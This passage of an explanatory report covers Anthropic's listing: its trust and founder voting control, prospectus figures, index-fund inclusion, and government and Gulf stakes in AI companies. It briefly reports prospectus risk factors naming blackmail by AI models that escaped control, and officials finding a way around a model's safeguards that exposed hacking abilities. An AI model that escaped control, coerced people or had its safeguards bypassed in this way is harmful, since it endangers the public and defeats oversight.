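This matters most if the trust ever loses confidence in Dario Amodei, the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss him directly. Its directors would have to vote him out, and if the other three directors supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree.

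Under Delaware law, selling the company requires approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the votes. Four founders can provide that majority on their own. The trust's four directors can block a sale if they all vote against it, and the founders can block a sale that the board supports.

If a competitor offered $150 a share, four founders could reject the offer even if every Class A holder outside the founding group wanted to accept. If the competitor instead bought shares directly from investors, it would end up with less than half the votes and no say over the trust's seats. If the board and the founders accepted $60 a share, other shareholders could not block the deal, and the MPower ruling suggests that the directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to seek the highest price. Employees might have a say if Class E's limited voting rights covered a sale.

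Changing the trust's powers is the hardest of the three to analyse. Before the listing, the charter allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a large majority of several share classes. But when Anthropic created the trust, it also described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic justified these provisions by calling the trust an experiment. The trust agreement was not public at the time, but loops inferred that it must contain them.

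Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. On that reading, the founders need the employees' votes, and outside shareholders can neither start nor block such a change. Employees may not be an independent check, since they work for the founders, and those who have pledged the most stock have the most votes. Anthropic's staff and founders would together have a formal way to overrule the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to bring Altman back in November 2023.

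### When the founders leave

The Class F share has no time limit, but it disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. A majority of the members decides how to vote the share, so if only three remained, two people could control 50.1% of the vote.

The Class E and Class F shares expire at the same time. Class A holders could then elect the directors whom the founders now choose. The trust would keep its share, which has no expiry date, and would become the most powerful body in the company. The founders and employees would presumably no longer be able to overrule it.

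The board would also split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year to a three-year term. Companies once widely used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director yearly. An investor who wanted to replace all the directors open to a public vote could need three annual meetings, and would still face the trust's majority on the board.

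Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. If someone with no commitment to its mission acquired that share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, which leave them wide discretion.

### What the prospectus made public

Investors in a private funding round normally see a company's accounts before they buy, but the public had mostly seen Anthropic's *run-rate revenue*, which scales up recent sales to a full year. In its S-1, Anthropic reported revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and an operating profit of $1.0 billion for the second quarter of 2026, a margin of 8%. It also explained that run-rate revenue is not a forecast, varies with the holidays, and includes sales to customers whom it later cuts off for breaking its rules.

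The S-1 also reported an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion, of which $113.2 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. The remaining $19.7 billion is a better measure of how far the cost of building Anthropic had exceeded its income.

Seven versions of the document are now public, starting with the confidential draft from June. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), written by a deal lawyer, compares them. Anthropic dropped a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and replaced several growth measures with figures from its past accounts. The *Docket* attributes these edits to comments from the SEC's staff. The SEC had not yet published those comments when trading began, so investors bought without seeing them.

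The most important change was Class F, a founder share affecting control that Anthropic added after the first draft. Investors in the May round therefore bought into a company whose main unusual feature was the trust's share. Private investors with voting preferred shares also elected one of the seven directors, whose approval mattered for some new share issues. Investors who bought in November paid 41% more and have no reserved board seat.

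The first public version of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, did not contain third-quarter results. Mowshowitz found many other financial figures blank, although he did not think investors needed them to understand the business. The updated prospectus of 10 November included third-quarter results, which were worse than might have been expected from the second-quarter figures. Anthropic had made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. Investors had eight days to consider this before Anthropic set the price.

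### The safety risks in the prospectus

Anthropic warns investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI. It also lists dangers including sophisticated cyberattacks and blackmail by models that have escaped control. It says it may not be able to prevent its models from causing harm or protect itself from the resulting claims. It also warns that pursuing its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

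Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by shareholders who might later say they weren't warned, so a risk's appearance in a prospectus is poor evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. He also points out that Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to speed up AI development, and that it expects to lose to competitors otherwise. Many safety researchers regard this use of AI as especially dangerous because people may be unable to keep up with the development.

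Anthropic's risk factors also cover losses that it may be unable to insure. Suppose an AI company has $200 billion of assets and owes lenders and suppliers $50 billion in unsecured debt. One of its models causes $500 billion of uninsured damage, and the courts hold the company liable for all of it. Claims total $550 billion, so each creditor, including the victims, recovers about 36% of what it is owed. The victims receive $182 billion and bear the other $318 billion themselves. The shareholders lose their whole investment but owe nothing more.

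Shareholders keep all the profits of a risky decision but bear only part of its worst result, so they have reason to accept more risk than the public would. This is a good argument against giving them control of a company that builds dangerous technology. It also applies to the founders, who each still owned shares worth almost $20 billion after the listing. Their pledge to give away 80% of their stock weakens their incentive to take risks but does not remove it.

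The prospectus leaves some doubt about who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, has not seen an explicit rule that leaves the decision to the board. OpenAI's agreement with California is clearer, because it names a committee that can halt a release. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both chosen by the trust.

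### How index funds bring in pension savers

Many people will own Anthropic shares without choosing them. An index fund buys the companies on a published list, usually in proportion to their size, and many workplace pensions automatically put members' savings into such funds. The organisations that compile the lists therefore strongly influence who owns a newly listed company.

Index providers have relaxed several of their rules. In 2017, S&P Dow Jones Indices barred companies with several share classes from joining the S&P 500, but it lifted the ban in 2023. Since 1 May 2026, Nasdaq has allowed large new listings into its Nasdaq-100 index after 15 days of trading. Anthropic's fifteenth trading day falls around 10 December. Nasdaq also counts unlisted shares when it measures a company's size, so Anthropic's Class N stock helps the company qualify.

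The listing's effect on a saver with money in an index fund depends heavily on how many of Anthropic's shares the index counts. If a hypothetical index worth $40 trillion before Anthropic joins counts all $1.1 trillion of Anthropic's existing shares, a saver with $100,000 in the fund will own about $2,700 of Anthropic. If it counts only the $81.3 billion of shares sold to the public, the saver will own about $200.

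Funds that track an index must buy shares in any company that joins it, regardless of price. If funds worth $500 billion tracked the invented index and it counted all of Anthropic's shares, they would need about $13 billion of the stock, a sixth of the amount on sale in the offering. Many early investors cannot sell for months after a listing, so purchases on this scale could push up the price. Some private investors accuse the companies and banks of planning to sell to pension savers at inflated prices. The rules make that possible, but a price rise after a listing does not by itself show that anyone planned it.

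Other indexes may take longer. The S&P 500 has traditionally required a company to have made a net profit over the previous four quarters combined. If S&P applies this test to Anthropic, accounting losses on the company's convertible notes could keep it out even when its business makes money.

Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's public benefit duty. Investors who dislike the founders' control can also pay less, or not buy at all. People who save through an index fund cannot avoid the shares without leaving the fund, but they benefit if other investors have already pushed the price down to reflect shareholders' weaker rights. They are worst off when the fund's own purchases push the price up.

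### Does founder control protect the mission?

Anthropic argues that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may put the public interest ahead of profit, but shareholders can vote them out at the next election. Anthropic has removed that threat, and it describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Anthropic spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrates it in Elon Musk. Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests over any period.

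Critics object that investors bear the risk but lack the means to correct mistakes. Voting to replace poor managers is one of a shareholder's main protections. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure would make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors.

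Past share returns don't settle the argument. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that among technology companies listed since 1980, those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so their control may be a result of success rather than its cause; share returns also don't measure safety.

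Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes, so he could ignore shareholders who wanted more caution. For years the company resisted those who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Anthropic's structure would give its founders the same freedom to ignore shareholders who thought a model was too dangerous, so the structure's value for safety depends on the founders remaining more cautious than their investors.

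The trust is supposed to reduce that dependence, and its financial independence is a strength, but the directors it elected are not as separate from the share price. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund set up by one of them, Reed Hastings, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, and that Liddell proposed to buy $3 million. Hastings would not profit personally from the fund's shares, but Liddell could profit from his own.

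Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trust less independent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to its safety promises only up to a point. The power to overrule the trust supports his view, but it also has a legitimate use, because without it nobody could hold trustees accountable for serious mistakes or for pursuing their own aims.

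Founder control does not reduce Anthropic's fixed payments for computing, which make any pause expensive. Sharma (2026) says in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the filing shows who can pause a release, and advises investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. The founders and the trust could withstand the shareholders' anger after such a miss, but Anthropic would still need to pay its suppliers and might want to sell more shares to do so.

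## Governments as shareholders in AI companies

Index funds will make many savers part-owners of Anthropic, but people without savings will own none of it. OpenAI has proposed that American AI companies give shares to the US government on the public's behalf. Several Gulf states have already bought shares in these companies for themselves.

### The 5% proposal

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), Sam Altman wanted other leading American developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, to give the same percentage. The companies would donate the shares to a new fund. Altman's model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.

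Avcioglu (2026) reports that Altman first raised the idea of government stakes in AI companies with the Trump administration in early 2025. On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters that such stakes would make Americans partners in the industry, and that all the major companies would come to the White House the following week to discuss the idea. Some of them had heard nothing about it and no meeting was on the calendar, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). Several of the newspaper's sources suspected that Altman had suggested the idea to Trump, and one said it was hard for a company to fail when the government was attached to it.

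Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Giving the government shares would not create a guarantee, but the government would lose money if OpenAI failed, so officials would have another reason to prevent that.

OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to please Washington. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that in June the White House asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Altman argues that a financial stake is the best way for the public to share in AI's gains, and he may well believe this while also wanting the government's favour.

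Nobody has said whether the government's shares would carry voting rights. Under its agreement with California, the OpenAI Foundation must approve almost any new shares that carry the right to vote on OpenAI's directors. The government would therefore need the Foundation's consent to get a vote on the board. At Anthropic, a 5% stake entirely in Class A shares would carry about 4% of the general vote. At either company, the government would have far more influence as a regulator than as a shareholder.

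### The responses

Asked about OpenAI's offer in a CNBC interview on the day of the report, Trump talked instead about the government's stake in the chip maker Intel (CNBC, *Transcript*, 2026). A source told Reuters that the administration had not discussed a stake with Anthropic. David Sacks, who by then had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, had already publicly opposed federal stakes in AI companies, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

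Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to receive ten times as much. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, which would pay it by issuing one new share for every existing one. The government would also get seats on their boards, according to Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. Unlike OpenAI's offer, which mainly concerns money, the bill would therefore also give the public control.

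Trump ruled out nationalising the AI companies in an interview that TIME published on 1 October. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By early December no company had announced a transfer of shares. The Financial Times' sources thought the plan might need an act of Congress, and paying dividends to citizens almost certainly would, because Congress controls federal spending.

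White House officials said on 1 December that Trump was seriously considering a government stake in Nvidia, although he had not raised it with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Nvidia does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November and are likely to investigate the government's existing stakes when they take over in January.

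### What 5% would be worth

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company is worth $42.6 billion. Divided among about 342 million US residents, that is

$42.6 billion ÷ 342 million ≈ $125 each.

If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would receive about $5 annually. The table shows the same calculation for the larger proposals. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, by Hill and Menke, values a 5% stake in six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) at about $800 billion. Sanders's office estimates that his fund could reach $7 trillion.

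| Public holding | Value | Per US resident | Yearly payout at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of six companies | $800 billion | $2,340 | $94 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |

OpenAI loses money and pays no dividend, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay people anything, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Hill and Menke understand Altman's plan as a trust that the government would eventually use up. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and the price rose 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or roughly $410 a year for each resident, and then have no shares left. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds $2.2 trillion and pays out of its returns.

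If OpenAI gave the government new shares, the value would come from existing shareholders, whose percentages would each shrink by a twentieth. Up to about $11 billion of the $42.6 billion gift would come from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that already has a duty to benefit humanity and that held 26% of the company before the latest funding round.

### The Intel precedent

In August 2025, the US government acquired nearly 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, days after Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over past ties to China. The money consisted of $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a defence chip programme, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The government paid with public money that it had already promised Intel without asking for shares, though Trump told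 CNBC that it had made "zero investment".

The US government's stake rose to $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. At the lower value, the government has a paper gain of $32 billion, or about $94 for each resident. In an earlier rescue, the government put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker General Motors during the 2008 financial crisis and lost about $10 billion when it sold its shares (Fortune, 2025).

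Before the Intel deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the shares would be non-voting. Intel instead issued ordinary shares, but the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

The government also received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. That price is about a fifth of the one implied by a $41 billion stake. Exercising the warrant would cost Intel's other shareholders more than $15 billion, so Intel has a strong reason to keep the factories even though the government can't formally veto a sale.

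OpenAI's proposal lacks most of these features. Intel needed the money, and the government could use grants that Congress had already approved under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. OpenAI would receive no money for its shares, and nobody has suggested a condition like the one on Intel's factories.

The government's arrangement with U.S. Steel is a better model if the aim is control. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government obtained a *golden share*, which lets it veto certain decisions, such as plant closures. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the release of dangerous models without giving it any profit from those releases.

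### Other ways to share the gains

OpenAI's plan for the shares began with *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper it published in April 2026. The paper proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would buy "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The paper left companies and policymakers to decide who would contribute and how much. The 5% donations would be one way to start the fund.

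Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5% unemployment, it would expand the government's existing investment accounts for newborns to cover every working-age adult. Companies could contribute shares to these accounts, which currently hold only index funds. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move for work. At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would mainly extend unemployment benefits.

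Regular payments to much of the population would begin only if AI caused unprecedented unemployment. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says these might include a basic income, funded by new taxes. Dario Amodei has suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on investment gains, according to Fortune (2026). Neither proposal sets a rate. Anthropic and OpenAI together had sales of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. A 5% tax on those sales would raise $5.4 billion a year, about $16 for each resident. A tax on profits would raise very little from the two companies today.

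Payments linked to unemployment would also miss the case where AI makes a few shareholders extremely rich while most people keep their jobs at lower wages. Anthropic acknowledges this and wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of national income too.

The *windfall clause* ties payments to profits instead. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits so large that they could hardly come from anything but a transformative breakthrough. It would sign early, while such profits seemed unlikely and the promise cost little. Their sample schedule measures a company's yearly profit against the output of the whole world economy. The company gives

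- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above 10%

World output is now about $120 trillion, so the first payments would begin at a yearly profit of $120 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its October quarter, which is about $261 billion a year, and would owe 1% of the $141 billion above the threshold, or $1.4 billion. A company that made $2 trillion would owe

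1% × $1.08 trillion + 20% × $0.8 trillion ≈ $171 billion.

If investors valued that company at 20 times its profit, a 5% stake would be worth $2 trillion and could pay out 4% of that, or $80 billion, each year. The windfall clause would therefore pay more if the company were extremely successful, but the government's stake would be worth something from the first day. Shared equally, the $171 billion from the clause would come to about $21 for each person in the world, while the $80 billion from the stake would come to about $234 for each US resident and nothing for people elsewhere.

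| Proposal | What companies would give | When people would benefit | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund with 5% stakes | 5% of their shares, once | When the fund paid out | Nobody, until companies sign contracts or Congress passes a law |
| Sanders's bill | New shares equal to half the company, once | When the fund paid out or spent money | Tax authorities, if the bill passes |
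| Anthropic's accounts | Possibly shares, amount unstated | When holders withdrew money | Depends on the law that Congress passes |
| Anthropic's tax-funded payments | New taxes, rates unstated | At unprecedented unemployment | Tax authorities, if Congress passes a law |
| Windfall clause | A rising share of very large profits | After those profits arrived | Whoever signed the contract with the company |

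Enforcement is the windfall clause's main weakness. A company rich enough to trigger the clause could shift profits to a subsidiary, or press the charity on the other side of the contract to accept less. No frontier AI company has announced signing a windfall clause.

OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns came closest, but the company replaced it in October 2025, before it had produced a payment. A company may easily promise to give up an extreme profit but find the promise hard to keep once that profit looks possible.

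### Would a shareholder regulate less well?

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams", according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. An official deciding whether a model can be released would know that a delay could reduce the value of the government's shares.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, after officials discovered a way around their safeguards that could expose Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic had to disable Mythos for all users for about two weeks, according to Mint's *Trump administration and Anthropic did not have talks about government taking stakes*. OpenAI faced a much milder measure that month, a request to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, which it accepted.

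The government owned no shares in either company, and it acted quickly against both. This fits DeHaven's view that a government without a stake is freer to intervene. But the government still did not look impartial, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over contract terms, and Trump had called its staff "leftwing nut jobs". The weakness officials found in the safeguards was a legitimate reason to act, but outsiders cannot tell how much the political quarrel also influenced the decision.

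A stake would give the Treasury little added incentive to avoid restricting an AI company. If an order to withhold a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% government stake would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12 per resident, far less than the harm a dangerous model could do. But politicians may care more about the share price than the Treasury does. Trump has repeatedly cited the government's gain on its Intel shares as a personal success, and he complained to CNBC that he got no credit for it.

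Nvidia's chip sales to China are more direct evidence that money can affect export controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. Officials had restricted these exports for national security reasons, but under the new terms the government would earn more if it allowed more of them.

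If the government held 5% of every large developer, as Altman proposes, it would have less financial reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. But it would still have reason to favour large developers over start-ups and over anyone who wanted the whole industry to slow down.

Separating the people who manage the shares from those who regulate would help more. Norway, for example, has its central bank manage its fund. In the United States, the Commerce Department both negotiated the Intel stake and issued the June order against Anthropic. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Mint that the government's portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

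The public cannot easily check the deals. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reports that 22 of the deals on the institute's list of 41 companies had only been announced. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to show congressional committees the unredacted terms of its past investments, but it would also expressly authorize the Pentagon to buy stakes in mineral and battery suppliers until 2037.

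### Gulf state funds

Gulf states buy shares in AI companies through state-backed investors. MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI, has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and was one of Stargate's first investors. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's state fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company that put $3 billion into xAI early in 2026 and received SpaceX shares when xAI merged with SpaceX.

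These stakes are small percentages of the companies. If Humain bought its xAI shares at the reported $230 billion valuation, the merger terms gave it about 0.26% of SpaceX. No Gulf fund has a publicly known board seat at OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX. Any rights to information or to take part in later funding rounds would be in private contracts. American disclosure rules would not reveal much more, because both the federal rules for listed companies and New York's new law for private AI developers start at 5% ownership.

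When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought the largest portion for about $500 million. The shares had no voting rights.

In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment. He estimated that the region could supply $100 billion or more and wrote that, without it, Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers. He admitted unhappily that the money would probably enrich dictators, but he called the idea that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

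Amodei thought building the largest data centres in the Gulf was more dangerous than selling shares, because it would put powerful AI within the physical reach of authoritarian governments. He wanted purely financial investment, but worried that investors could gain "soft power" if Anthropic hoped they would also invest in its next funding round. His answer was to take only the money he could get without conditions.

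The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic's next funding round less than two months later. Anthropic's need for Gulf money has probably fallen since. Its listing and the sale to its suppliers raised about $105 billion in November 2026, roughly what Amodei thought the whole region could offer.

OpenAI and xAI accepted both money and data centres. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati company G42, a founding partner of MGX. xAI agreed to develop a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia with Humain. A government shareholder that also hosts a company's data centre has more ways to put pressure on the company, because it controls the site's land, power supply and permits.

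### How the United States reviews foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The leading AI companies probably qualify. But a small stake falls within this power only if it gives the investor at least one of the following:

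- a seat on the board, an observer seat or the right to nominate someone for one
- access to important technical information that is not public
- a part in decisions about the technology, the infrastructure or the data

The size of an investment does not determine whether CFIUS can review it. A Gulf fund could pay $17 billion for 2% of OpenAI and stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction if it took no observer seat or other right that triggers review, while a fund that paid $1 million for shares and an observer seat could be reviewed.

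Companies file most deals voluntarily, but CFIUS can review a deal that nobody filed. A fund owned by a foreign state must file before acquiring at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive companies. Certain investments in critical technology also require a filing. A full review can take 90 days, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. CFIUS can also allow a deal on conditions, such as barring the investor from technical information.

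Investors can adapt, as G42 did with Cerebras, a chip maker that supplies OpenAI. G42 agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras's shares in 2024, when it was also by far the company's largest customer. A CFIUS review delayed Cerebras's plan to list on the stock market. The two companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction over it. CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025. The change did not affect G42's importance to Cerebras as a customer, which the rules on small stakes do not cover.

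CFIUS review also misses the soft power that worried Amodei, because it covers only formal rights, and an investor that might finance the next round has influence before it receives any. Washington has another source of leverage over Gulf governments, which need its permission to import Nvidia's most advanced chips. It could withhold that permission if a fund misused its position. But in 2025 the Trump administration reached agreements under which the Emirates would both buy chips and invest more in American data centres, so refusing an Emirati investment could now put a wider trade deal at risk.

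The president also makes the final decision on a contested investment, and Trump's family has done business with MGX. In 2025 the fund bought a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which the Trump family partly owns. The issuer of such a currency can earn interest on the money that backs it for as long as people hold the currency.
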